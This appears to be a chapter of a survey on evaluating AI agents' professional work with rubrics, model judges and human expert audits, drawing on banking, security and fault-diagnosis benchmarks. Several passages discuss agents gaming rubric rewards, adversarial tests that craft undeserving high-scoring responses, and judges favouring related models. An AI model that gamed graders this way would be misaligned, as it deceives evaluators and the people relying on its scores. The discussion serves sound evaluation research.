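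BankerToolBench shows how much the two kinds of score can differ. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models tested, scored at least 80%, the benchmark's pass mark, on 16% of tasks, but passed every "critical" criterion on only 2%. Bankers had reviewed those criteria to confirm that failing any one would make the work unacceptable to a client. Unless the grader was wrong, at least seven in eight of the deliverables that reached the pass mark therefore failed at least one critical criterion.

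Grading errors matter more when there are vetoes, meaning criteria that a report must pass to be accepted. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a report meets, it rejects 5% of good reports when there is one veto. With ten vetoes and independent errors, it rejects $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. UpBench counts a job as complete only if it passes every criterion labelled critical or important. This rule is simple to explain, but it gives a grader many chances to wrongly reject good work.

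In *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), which evaluates bank presentations, the judge awards up to 100 points across eight criteria and separately decides whether a managing director could send the presentation as it is. A single figure that a reader cannot verify, or a single contradiction between pages, rules out a "yes" regardless of the score. Scoring separately is useful when evaluators want to measure progress on work that is not yet good enough to use.

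### What counts as meeting a criterion

Every criterion in the login rubric is pass or fail. A report that cites log entries for nine of its ten events fails the fifth criterion, just like a report that cites none. A graded criterion would give it 90% of the points, but graders would also have to agree on how much credit to give. Lau and colleagues use only pass-or-fail criteria, but use enough of them that a report can earn partial credit by passing some. Wang and colleagues allow a graded criterion if the points follow a count, such as 0 to 4 points for how many of four named risk measures a report lists. *RubricCraft* (2026), which generates and tests rubrics for spreadsheet work, warns that graded credit and binary success measure different things even when they are on the same scale. An average of 80% might mean that every report was 80% complete, or that 80% of the reports were complete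 and the rest were useless.

Designers also have to decide whether to grade only the result or also how the agent reached it. The verdict in Report B might have been a guess, and the criterion about the device gives credit for evidence that supports the verdict. Sometimes the client needs the method as well as the answer. One agent in BankerToolBench did all the calculations for a merger in its own program and wrote the results into a spreadsheet as fixed numbers. A banker could not have used the spreadsheet to try a different price, even if every number had been right, and the work scored 22 out of 100. But a criterion that requires a particular method can fail a sound report that used another, such as one that proved the theft from the accountant's phone records. It is safest to require only steps that any sound method would include, or that the client will need later.

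If a task has one correct answer, the criterion can state it with a tolerance. For example, one banker's rubric accepts earnings of \$2.70 per share, give or take \$0.05. If the request leaves the assumptions open, several answers may be right, and the criterion has to list them or test whether the answer follows from the assumptions the agent chose. *MBABench-2.0* instead sets house standards for conventions that professional codes leave open, so that only one answer is correct. This is fair if the agent knows the standards. One presentation in BankerToolBench failed a criterion because it used Netflix's red instead of the bank's blue. That criterion is reasonable only if the request gave the bank's colours or pointed to its style.

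Evaluators then need something to compare a score with. Lau and colleagues had 21 bankers rate deliverables without using the rubric, and chose a pass mark of 80% because it best predicted whether a banker would say the work needed at most light edits. Deliverables that passed were 3.35 times as likely to get that rating as those that failed. A second banker was 3.68 times as likely to give that rating if the first had given it as if the first had not. The 3.35 figure is probably somewhat too high, because they used the same ratings to choose the pass mark and to test it.

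Wang and colleagues compared agents with human professionals. The professionals' documents averaged 73.7 on the rubric, and three agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3, with overlapping uncertainty intervals over 20 tasks. With a pass mark of 80 and no human comparison, the agents would have looked inadequate, even though the average human document would also have failed. METR's maintainers provided the same kind of check for code when they reviewed human changes. A human document would win almost by definition under a rubric derived from it, so Wang and colleagues used criteria from other documents of the same type to keep the comparison fair.

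### How three benchmarks get their criteria

| | BankerToolBench | UpBench | FinProBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 322 | 20 |
| Criteria per task | about 150 on average | 5 to 20 | 38 to 49 |
| Source of the criteria | bankers' own work, compared with agents' attempts | job posts and their attachments | 1,723 published documents from 57 occupations |
| Who wrote them | bankers, with model-written drafts and templates | expert freelancers, eight of them named | language models, with optional expert review |
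| Importance | weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10 | critical, important, optional, pitfall | weights of 1, 2, 3 and 5, and penalties |

Lau and colleagues consulted 502 bankers. Of these, 322 answered surveys about their work and what they wanted from AI, 8 gave interviews, and 172 spent more than 5,700 hours building the tasks. That is about 57 hours for each published task, including the time bankers spent doing the tasks themselves. This effort produced evidence that the other two benchmarks lack, because bankers' independent ratings can show whether they would use work that scores highly. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, calls this criterion validity, meaning that scores correlate with an external measure. It distinguishes this from content validity, which asks whether the criteria cover the intended domain, and construct validity, which asks whether the measure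 behaves as theory predicts.

Clients paid for every task in UpBench, which is evidence that the tasks matter to someone. There is weaker evidence that the criteria capture what those clients wanted, because the freelancers who wrote the rubrics did not see the original deliverables or the messages between client and freelancer. If a client cared about something but left it out of the job post, the rubric probably omits it too. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that passing a rubric is not the same as client acceptance, and that they did not measure how often graders agree.

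Wang and colleagues try to infer unstated requirements from existing documents. Every report by a stockbroker's analyst contains a section on risks, for example, even if nobody asks for one. For each occupation, they collected at least 20 documents from at least three institutions, had a language model list the features of each, and kept the features that appeared in at least 60% of the documents. About 65% of the resulting criteria carry over across tasks in the same occupation, and they estimate that reusing them cuts the work per task from four hours to 35 minutes.

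To test whether real documents were necessary, the researchers also had a model write criteria from the task prompt alone. They then compared both sets of criteria with standards extracted from documents they had set aside. For 30 occupations with familiar types of document, such as research reports, the prompt-only criteria covered 89.2% of the standards and the document-based criteria covered 90.7%. For 27 more specialised occupations, which rely on statutory or internal formats, the figures were 78.0% and 99.1%. Real documents evidently help when the conventions are obscure. But a feature can be common because it is valuable or because people copy it, and no independent practitioners assessed which was true. Public documents may also differ from the internal work that most employees do.

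### Defects and how designers find them

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of rubrics into nine types. The types draw on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. The table illustrates each type with a bad criterion for the login report.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The report is clear and professional." |
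| Ungrounded verification | "The times are correct," with no list of the correct times |
| Bundled requirements | One mark for giving the address, the device and the verdict together |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about who used the account |
| Rigidity | Requires the phrase "account takeover" |
| Redundancy | One mark for reporting the forwarding rule and another for mentioning it |
| Hackability | A mark for citing ten log entries, relevant or not |
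| Misalignment | Grades advice on password policy, which nobody requested |
| Wrong weights | Five points for headings and one for the verdict |

Wrong weights are hard to spot because each criterion can look sensible by itself. Aich and colleagues checked 60 rubrics that human experts had written for office and command-line tasks. For each task, a language model invented five expert profiles and labelled each criterion essential or not from each expert's point of view. If $n$ of $N$ simulated experts rate a criterion essential, its content validity ratio is $(n - N/2)/(N/2)$, which is 0.6 for four out of five. The ranking by this ratio could be compared with the ranking by weight in 48 rubrics, and 10 of these gave more weight to criteria with lower ratios. Because the panel was simulated, the result shows that the model's labels conflicted with the human experts' weights, and the human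 experts may sometimes have been right.

The same study calculated how much of the score a response keeps if it fails one essential criterion and passes everything else. Report A, one such response, kept 75%. The average across the 60 rubrics was 95%. The 95% figure is a worst case, because it assumes the response fails the essential criterion with the lowest weight, but it helps explain why a weighted average can hide a serious failure.

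Asking a model to proofread a rubric does not work very well. Aich and colleagues inserted known defects into sound rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the defect or say that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics. A simple classifier using statistics such as the content validity ratio identified 75% of the inserted defects, but it could compare each damaged rubric with its original, which a designer would not have. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, warns that using a bad enough rubric is worse than having no rubric.

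Trying a rubric on work of known quality is a better test. Wang and colleagues require a rubric to distinguish a professional's document from deliberately worsened versions. *RubricCraft* checks whether a rubric's grades match human judgements, separate different solutions, and stay the same when a judge grades the work again. It does not treat wider gaps between grades as better in themselves, since a rubric could separate reports by length rather than quality.

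### Agreement without validity

Suppose two graders keep disagreeing about how definite a verdict has to be, so the designer of the login rubric deletes the criterion about the verdict. The rubric is now more reliable, because the graders agree on every remaining criterion. But Report A scores 15 out of 15 and Report B scores 8, even though following Report A would leave the attacker in the system.

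Rewording can have a similar effect. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a popular way to repair rubrics, in which another model clarifies the clauses that model judges disagree on. Five judges from three companies graded news summaries using the original rubric, versions with its most disputed clauses clarified, and versions with other clauses clarified. Han and Kim set their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

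Clarifying the disputed clauses raised the judges' agreement with each other by 0.069, from 0.577, on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two graders. Clarifying other clauses had little effect, so the method found the clauses responsible for disagreement. But the judges' agreement with human experts on how to rank the summaries barely changed (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). A model that clarifies a vague clause has to choose one meaning, and the judges may have converged on one that the experts did not share.

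The same procedure did not clearly improve agreement or validity on medical conversations or general chat. The evidence that agreement can rise without validity improving therefore comes from one set of summaries, and the interval does not rule out a small gain in validity. It is still enough to show that designers cannot take rising agreement among judges as proof that a revision worked. They need to compare the grades with something outside the rubric, such as ratings from practitioners who have not seen it.

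### Agents that learn the list

Rubrics favour qualities that are easy to put into words, and training on rubric scores, like training on automatic tests, can reward false passes. The first problem follows from UpBench's design. A freelancer can check in seconds that a text has between 90 and 120 words, but a rule like this can't measure whether the text would persuade anyone. Yi and colleagues say that their rubrics do not fully capture taste, polish and communication, which all affect whether a client accepts the work.

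Defenders of long rubrics can reply that 150 specific criteria capture much of what experts care about, including things an expert in a hurry forgets. The bankers' blind comparisons partly support this. When GPT-5.4 competed with Grok 4, a much weaker model on this benchmark, bankers' overall preferences matched the rubric scores in 97.8% of the comparisons that had a winner. When it competed with Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores were closer, agreement fell to 75.9% overall and to 51.7% for formatting, which is about chance. Lau and colleagues attribute the formatting result to senior bankers' decision to give presentation little weight. The closer contest had only 30 pairs, so it is hard to conclude more than that the rubric detects large differences reliably and small ones less reliably.

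*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) defends rubrics on different grounds, arguing that a rubric records judgements someone has already made. In its experiment on exam answers, cheap models with a rubric gave the same scores as the most expensive ones. Without the rubric, scores rose and differed more between models, so replacing a rubric with a grader's general impression would probably make grading worse. But nearly all the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric, and the shop's choice of host has no official answer.

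Designers can also make a rubric harder to exploit. *MBABench-2.0* hides its rubric from the agents, whereas UpBench gives it to them along with the job. Wang and colleagues include criteria that count only if the answer is consistent with other parts of the work. In the login rubric, for example, a report might earn the four points for the forwarding rule only if its verdict explains the rule correctly. Report A would then score 55% and fall below Report B even without a veto. *PReMISE* (2026) tests a rubric by trying to exploit it. One model reads the rubric and writes a response meant to score well without deserving to, a judge grades the response, and a separate verifier checks whether high-scoring responses deserve their scores. This can expose a weak rubric before training starts if the verifier detects exploits that the judge misses.

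There is little direct evidence on training. Lau and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 32B, on 80 of their tasks, using only the rubric score as the reward. On the other 20 tasks, scored from 0 to 1, the smaller model improved from 0.01 to as much as 0.13 and the larger from 0.03 to as much as 0.14. The records showed more frequent tool use and no sign of cheating. That is mildly reassuring, but a model that starts near zero can gain points just by producing the requested files, without gaming the rest of the rubric. The gains were also measured with the same kind of rubric that supplied the reward. A more informative test would be to train a strong agent and have bankers who have never seen the rubric compare its work from before and after training.

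## Who applies the criteria: model judges and human experts

A security analyst could check a report on the suspicious login against the task's eight criteria in a few minutes. BankerToolBench has about 150 criteria per task, so comparing ten agents on its 100 tasks takes about 150,000 verdicts. Most evaluators have a model judge give these verdicts, and use people to find out how far they can trust the judge.

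### From a single prompt to an agent that opens the files

The simplest model judge is one request to a language model, containing the task, a criterion and the text of the work. The model returns "met" or "unmet", usually with a reason. This is enough when the text contains all the evidence, as it does for the criterion "States that someone other than the accountant used the account." However, a judge that receives only a spreadsheet's displayed values cannot check the bankers' requirement that key values come from formulas, because a cell displays 2.70 whether it holds a formula or a typed number.

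Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, compared four judges that receive different evidence:

- AutoRubric reads the record of the agent's steps and never opens the finished files. It can find the command that wrote a formula, but it can't see what a slide looks like.
- Archipelago compares the files from before and after the agent's work, converts the changed documents to text, and puts that text in a separate prompt for each criterion.
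- Agent-as-a-Judge is an agent that finds and reads files, following a sequence of steps that its designers fixed in advance.
- Gandalf is an agent with a terminal. It decides for each criterion which files to open and which calculations to run.

If a criterion requires earnings of \$2.70 per share, Gandalf can open the spreadsheet in its original format, read the cell's formula and recalculate the figure. Gandalf starts after the graded agent has finished, and it works on a copy of the files, so it cannot alter the agent's original work.

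### Testing the judges against bankers

To test the judges, Dücker and colleagues built BankerVerifierBench, a set of criteria that bankers had already graded. They drew 24 BankerToolBench tasks at random and took one attempt at each, half by Gemini 2.5 Pro and half by GLM-5. The tasks' rubrics contain 2,464 criteria, and two practising investment bankers independently checked each one in the original files. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements and corrected some other verdicts. According to the final labels, the agents met 66.3% of the criteria.

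A judge that answers "met" every time, without opening a file, would therefore be right 66.3% of the time. It would also never find a fault. Dücker and colleagues avoid rewarding this by treating the unmet criteria as the thing to detect. Precision is the share of the judge's "unmet" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of the truly unmet criteria that the judge finds. F1 combines them:

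$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A judge that always answers "met" has an F1 of zero because it finds none of the unmet criteria. One that always answers "unmet" finds them all, but only 33.7% of its verdicts are correct, so its F1 is about 0.50. In an average run, Gandalf, running on Gemini 3 Flash, marked about 828 criteria unmet and was correct on 716 of them, out of 831 that were actually unmet. Its precision was 0.87, its recall 0.86 and its F1 0.864, and it judged 90.8% of all criteria correctly.

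The table gives the F1 scores and the cost of the model calls for one run over all 24 tasks. The scores combine three runs, except those marked with an asterisk, which come from a single run.

| Judge | Model | F1 on unmet criteria | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Gemini 3.8 Flash* | 0.895 | \$48.62 |
| Gandalf | GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | \$49.46 |
| Gandalf | GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.883 | \$14.00 |
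| Gandalf | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.866 | \$45.17 |
| Gandalf | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | \$9.81 |
| Archipelago | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.852 | \$46.73 |
| Gandalf | GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | \$19.83 |
| Gandalf | GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.847 | \$7.58 |
| Archipelago | GPT-5.4 | 0.765 | \$144.64 |
| Archipelago | GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.742 | \$20.78 |
| Gandalf | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* | 0.719 | \$6.16 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.702 | \$53.25 |

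Using a larger model made little difference, as GPT-5.4-Mini scored within 0.01 of GPT-5.4 at less than a third of the cost. The evidence on whether file access helps is mixed. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf scored far above Archipelago, which receives only extracted text, but with Gemini 3 Flash the difference was too small to be sure of. AutoRubric, which opens no files, misjudged 11.1% of the criteria with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 9.2% for Gandalf.

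Access mattered more on a second set of tasks, in which agents managed people's calendars, bookings and messages. Archipelago misjudged 21.8% of 396 criteria, AutoRubric 7.6% and Gandalf 5.3%. Extracted documents are poor evidence of whether an agent sent a message. AutoRubric presumably did better than Archipelago because the record of an agent's steps often shows it sending the message. A judge seems to need the specific evidence a criterion depends on, which may be in a file, a log or the state of a calendar. Dücker and colleagues have not released this second set, so nobody else can check the result.

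They also built Gandalf, the judge that did best. They compared whole systems, so the results don't show which feature of Gandalf helped. Reassuringly, RewardKit, a separately developed judge that also works as an agent with access to the original files, came within about 0.01 of Gandalf's F1 on each of four models and cost 24–44% less. Giving Gandalf written guidance on banking conventions, or access to the market-data tools the agents had used, made no measurable difference to F1. This may be because many of the criteria already state the expected number and the agents had saved the data they retrieved.

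Grading with a model judge can cost more than the work being graded. Producing the 24 attempts cost \$14.36. Grading them once with Gemini 3 Flash cost between \$9.81 with Gandalf and \$80.92 with AutoRubric, which resends the whole record of steps for every criterion. In money terms, the asymmetry Wei described, in which checking is much easier than doing, was small or absent here.

### What the banking criteria check

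Dücker and colleagues used a language model to sort the criteria into nine kinds of check. The table shows how common each kind is and how often each judge was wrong about it when using Gemini 3 Flash.

| Kind of check | Share of criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure from its inputs | 21.2% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 11.8% |
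| Inspect fonts, colours and layout | 16.5% | 16.1% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
| Match a number to the brief or source data | 16.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Confirm that sections, files and columns exist | 13.1% | 4.9% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
| Trace a value between sheets or files | 9.2% | 15.4% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| Check titles and labels | 9.1% | 9.0% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 9.7% |
| Governance and strategic narrative | 5.2% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 14.5% | 9.3% |
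| Check dates and their order | 5.0% | 7.0% | 14.1% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Check accounting conventions | 4.6% | 10.9% | 13.0% | 23.9% | 16.2% |

The judges did best on criteria that specify a number or a section to look for. All four had trouble with layout and with tracing a value from one file to another. Even though Gandalf opens the original files, it made slightly more tracing errors than AutoRubric.

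The 129 criteria under "Governance and strategic narrative" concern whether required disclosures are present and whether the written claims are consistent with the analysis. They don't show that the judges can grade strategy, though the name might suggest it. A memo that recommends buying a competitor could pass every check if it carries the right disclaimers and the savings it promises match the spreadsheet, even if the purchase would be ruinous. Some researchers have also asked models to judge whole business plans, which requires more than checking disclosures and consistency.

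These error rates may also be too low for current agents. Each task has only one attempt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5 are no longer leading models. A better agent will probably omit fewer sections and make more mistakes that take a banker some time to find.

### GDPval: professionals choose between two deliverables

A grader can also compare two pieces of work without a rubric. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and property management. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes a professional seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, another professional from the same occupation receives the request and two unlabelled deliverables, one from a professional and one from a model. This grader picks the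 better one or declares a tie.

Comparing the AI and human deliverables lets graders consider qualities that a rubric might omit, such as tone or layout. The human deliverable also provides a baseline, so nobody has to choose a pass mark. But a preference does not show whether either deliverable was good enough to use. The comparison was also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

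Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. They scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts $H$ and $A$ is $1 - |H - A|$, averaged over the deliverables. Agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

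Two graders who each picked a winner by tossing a coin would score 50%. The experts scored 20.8 points above that and the automated grader 15.7, so the five-point gap between them is about a quarter of the experts' margin over chance. OpenAI's researchers did not consider the automated grader a full substitute for experts. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader had no internet access, could run only Python, and had trouble with some fonts and sounds.

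Cost is the main reason to use a model judge anyway. In the main results, experts made nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across the 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Experts could save some time by ranking several models' work in one sitting, but repeating this for every new model would be expensive.

In the original study, the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues reported about 74% for the top model in a poster at ICLR 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did not state whether people or a model graded the work.

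OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, replaced this percentage with results from GDPval-AA, a version run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. GDPval-AA gives each model a terminal and web access, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies that a panel of judges compares the deliverables in pairs. These judges are models. The results are Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a competitor rated $d$ points higher than another should win with probability

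$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship, rated about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. By this formula, the judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra led Sol on most of Artificial Analysis's other tests. On this test, Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have done less work on each deliverable.

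The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* puts the professionals' work at roughly 1,000 points on the scale introduced in June. OpenAI's July table rates GPT-5.5 at about 1,494. If both figures are right, the panel would prefer GPT-5.5's work to a professional's about 94% of the time. That is well above the 84.9% OpenAI reported in April, even though the April figure counts every tie in the model's favour. The difference is a reason to have professionals repeat some of the comparisons. It doesn't establish that model judges rate models too highly, because the two evaluations ran the model differently and Elo ratings are less dependable across rating gaps this large.

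### Biases of model judges

Some judges are stricter than others, and F1 can hide this. On the banking criteria, Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash made about 115 false passes and 111 false fails per run. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it made about 22 false passes and 266 false fails. The F1 scores, 0.864 and 0.849, were too close to separate, but the agents would be reported as meeting 66% of the criteria with the first judge and 56% with the second. Agent-as-a-Judge, which made 296 false passes and 159 false fails, would give about 72%. All three judged the same work, so agents' scores from different judges may not be comparable.

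Instructions can also change how strict a judge is. The banking guidance that left Gandalf's F1 unchanged raised the share of criteria it marked as unmet by 2.2 percentage points. Dücker and colleagues point out that a strict judge can slow training by withholding rewards from good work, but they did not measure this effect.

Model judges may also favour work by related models. GDPval's grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with the experts when it graded strong OpenAI models. The experts also agreed less with each other on strong models, because it is harder to choose between deliverables of similar quality. That can't fully explain the grader's result, because it came closer to the experts' level of agreement with each other when it graded other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues link the result to earlier evidence that models often prefer their own responses. Favouritism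 remains unproven, because the agreement figures don't show which way the grader erred.

Using judges from several companies should reduce the influence of any one model's preferences, and GDPval-AA moved from one judge to three in June. Adding judges won't remove a preference they all share, which may be why agreement rose but validity did not in Han and Kim's experiment. The CHI 2026 map, a guide to a human-computer interaction conference, summarises another case, in which researchers working with communities in India on health questions in several languages found that automated judges could agree with each other but disagree with people.

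Information about the author can also affect a judge's evaluation. An abstract republished by OpenTrain AI reports that labels naming a human or an AI as the source of a text influenced both human and model judges. Hiding the author is an easy but imperfect precaution.

Polished presentation can affect a judge's view of the content. Artificial Analysis tries to limit this in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, by separately scoring pass-or-fail criteria, the quality of the analysis, and presentation. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the criteria and the analysis but worse on presentation, which a single overall preference would not have shown.

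### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

An evaluator doesn't need an unbiased judge to estimate how much of an agent's work is good. It is enough to measure the bias on a random sample. A person grades some of the work without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the evaluator adds the average difference to the judge's overall rate:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{judge's rate on all work} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) on the audited part}$$

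Suppose a model judge passes 72% of several thousand login reports. An analyst audits a random sample of 100 and passes 60, while the judge passes 70 of the same reports. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 10 percentage points higher than the analyst's, so the corrected rate for all the reports is 72 − 10 = 62%.

The analyst's own figure, 60%, is also an unbiased estimate. However, the judge passed 70% of the reports in the sample and 72% overall, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than the rest. The corrected estimate adjusts for this difference, while the analyst's figure doesn't.

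How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with the analyst about individual reports. Suppose that of the 100 reports, the judge alone passed 12 and the analyst alone passed 2. The standard error of the corrected rate is then about 3.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 55% to 69%. With the analyst's verdicts alone, the standard error is 4.9 points and the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Without the judge, the analyst would have to grade about 185 reports to get the same precision as the corrected rate. But if the judge alone passed 25 and the analyst alone passed 15, the judge's pass rate would still be 10 points higher than the analyst's, while the standard error of the corrected rate would rise to 6.2 points. The evaluator should then ignore the judge and use the analyst's 60%.

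The audit correction needs no separate estimates of the judge's error rates, so it avoids the instability of the earlier correction formula. It does need a random sample of the work being evaluated, so an evaluator comparing two agents should audit work from both. If the analyst looks only at reports that the judge found difficult, the average difference applies only to those reports. A hundred criteria from one report are weaker evidence than a hundred reports, because one misunderstanding can affect many criteria. For this reason, Dücker and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks.

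The correction fixes the overall rate but doesn't change individual verdicts. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf's overall rate on the banking criteria needs almost no correction because its false passes and false fails nearly cancel out, yet Gandalf still gives the wrong verdict on about 226 of the 2,464 criteria. Those errors may be acceptable when comparing agents, but they are much less acceptable for a security team that needs to know which login report missed an attacker.

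### When the experts disagree

Checking a model judge against human graders treats the human verdict as correct. Lau and colleagues compared their own model judge with human graders on 1,356 criteria from BankerToolBench. The judge matched the human consensus 88.2% of the time, while the two human graders matched each other 84.6% of the time. Lau and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as reliable as a trained human grader.

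This comparison makes the judge look more accurate relative to the human annotators than it is. A mistake by either of two annotators usually produces a disagreement, whereas only the judge's mistakes count when the evaluator compares it with a correct consensus. If the annotators err independently and equally often, 84.6% agreement means each is right about 91.6% of the time, because $0.916^2 + 0.084^2 \approx 0.846$. The judge's 88.2% is somewhat lower. On BankerVerifierBench, the same calculation gives about 96% for each banker, compared with about 91% for Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash and 92% with GPT-5.4. The bankers' true accuracy would be lower if they tended to make the same mistakes, but the judges are probably still less accurate than a careful banker.

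That calculation assumes that each criterion has a correct answer and that disagreements are mistakes. Most criteria on BankerVerifierBench do have a correct answer. The bankers disagreed on about 195 of them, and a senior reviewer who opens the spreadsheet can usually see who was right. GDPval's experts judged a broader question, which of two deliverables is better, and they agreed less. The two agreement figures use different scales, so the size of the drop means little. Some of the disagreement on GDPval is surely due to carelessness, but professionals may also want different things from the same document.

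Suppose ten security managers compare two reports on the login. Seven prefer the one with a firm verdict, because they want to act at once. Three prefer the one that explains what the logs cannot show, because they have seen firm verdicts turn out wrong. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a randomly chosen manager 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen managers agree with each other 53% of the time. The judge's rate is higher because it predicts the most common preference, which is not evidence that it understands logins better than the three managers in the minority.

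An evaluator can distinguish carelessness from a difference of view by having the same experts grade the same work again a few weeks later. Careless graders will contradict themselves, while graders with different priorities, like the mental-health experts mentioned earlier, will repeat their verdicts and still disagree with each other. Adding more graders will average out carelessness. If the disagreement comes from priorities, a larger panel only measures more precisely how opinion is divided, and reporting the split is more informative than reporting the average.

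The same problem limits the audit correction. In the example, the analyst passed 60 of 100 reports and the corrected rate was 62%. If a colleague with different priorities had passed 68 of the same reports, the corrected rate would have been 70%. Auditing more reports narrows the margin of error around each rate but not the gap between them, so someone has to decide whose priorities count. A company can settle that for login reports by writing a policy, but the online shop's directors have no such policy for choosing a host.

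## Agents and human analysts on security alerts and system faults

Whether an attacker had the accountant's password is a question of fact, even though security managers may want different things from a report on the suspicious login. Investigators can often settle such questions later, as the online shop's engineers did when they reversed the 13:52 change. If the accountant was asleep at home at 03:12, for example, someone else logged in. Such checks make routine diagnosis easier to evaluate than advice on choosing a host, but it is still harder to evaluate than a bug fix because confirming a cause can take days of an expert's time.

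An agent's false alarms are much easier to count than the attacks it misses. An analyst who follows up a false alarm soon finds that nothing is wrong, but if an agent closes an alert about a real attack, the company may not find out for months.

An agent can correctly diagnose a fault without collecting the evidence that would justify the diagnosis. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 754 faults created in two demonstration web applications, which agents investigate by querying saved output from diagnostic commands. For each fault, it lists the facts an investigator would have to observe to justify the diagnosis, allowing for alternative routes. In one case, a service sends requests only to programs that carry two particular labels, and the running programs lack one of them. An agent can notice that the service has nowhere to send requests, read its label rule and guess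 the rest without looking at the programs' labels. GPT-5 named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 68% of cases on each application. In 33.1% of all cases on one application and 29.4% on the other, it did so without collecting all the required facts, so nearly half of its correct diagnoses were incompletely supported. Some of these were probably reasonable inferences, since experienced engineers also skip checks when a cause seems obvious, but an evaluator cannot tell them from lucky guesses by looking only at the final answer.

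To test whether an agent's 90% confidence is accurate, an evaluator has to collect many diagnoses given that confidence and see whether about nine in ten are correct. One correct diagnosis is not enough to tell, and even 20 diagnoses are too few, because an agent that is right only 75% of the time has about a 9% chance of getting at least 18 right.

### Three comparisons that reports confuse

Suppose an agent and a group of analysts investigate the same 100 logins, and investigators later establish what happened in each. The agent is right about 80, analysts working without it are right about 60, and analysts who can read its reports are right about 72. All of the following results are true:

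| Comparison | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent against an answer key | 80% correct | How often is the agent right on these cases? |
| Agent against analysts | 20 points better | Would the agent do better than the people who now do the work? |
| Analysts with the agent against analysts without it | 12 points better | Does giving people the agent improve their work? |

In this example the agent does better without analysts, but a reader who sees only the 12-point improvement might conclude that they should work together. The agent's 80% score does not by itself show whether the cases were difficult. If unaided analysts had judged 95 of them correctly, the same score would be a reason not to use the agent for this work.

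The security studies below mostly compare assisted analysts with unassisted ones, while research on system faults mostly scores agents against an answer key.

### When one alert in twenty is real

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Its software raises an alert whenever activity matches a suspicious pattern, and most alerts turn out to be harmless. A program that catches no attacks can therefore score higher on accuracy than an agent that catches most of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks. A program that closes every alert is right 950 times, so its accuracy is 95%. An agent that catches 45 of the 50 attacks and correctly closes 855 of the 950 false alarms has an accuracy of only 90%.

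Precision and recall separate the two. The agent's recall is 90% (45 of 50), while the program's is zero. The agent's precision is lower than one might expect, because it flags 95 false alarms along with the 45 attacks, so only 32% of its warnings are correct. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the share of false alarms that the agent wrongly flags, and $\pi$ the share of alerts that are real, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

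If an agent flags 90% of real attacks ($r = 0.9$) and 10% of false alarms ($f = 0.1$), 32% of its warnings are right when 5% of alerts are real, and 90% are right when half of them are. A test with equal numbers of attacks and false alarms will therefore give a very misleading idea of how often the agent's warnings will be right in use.

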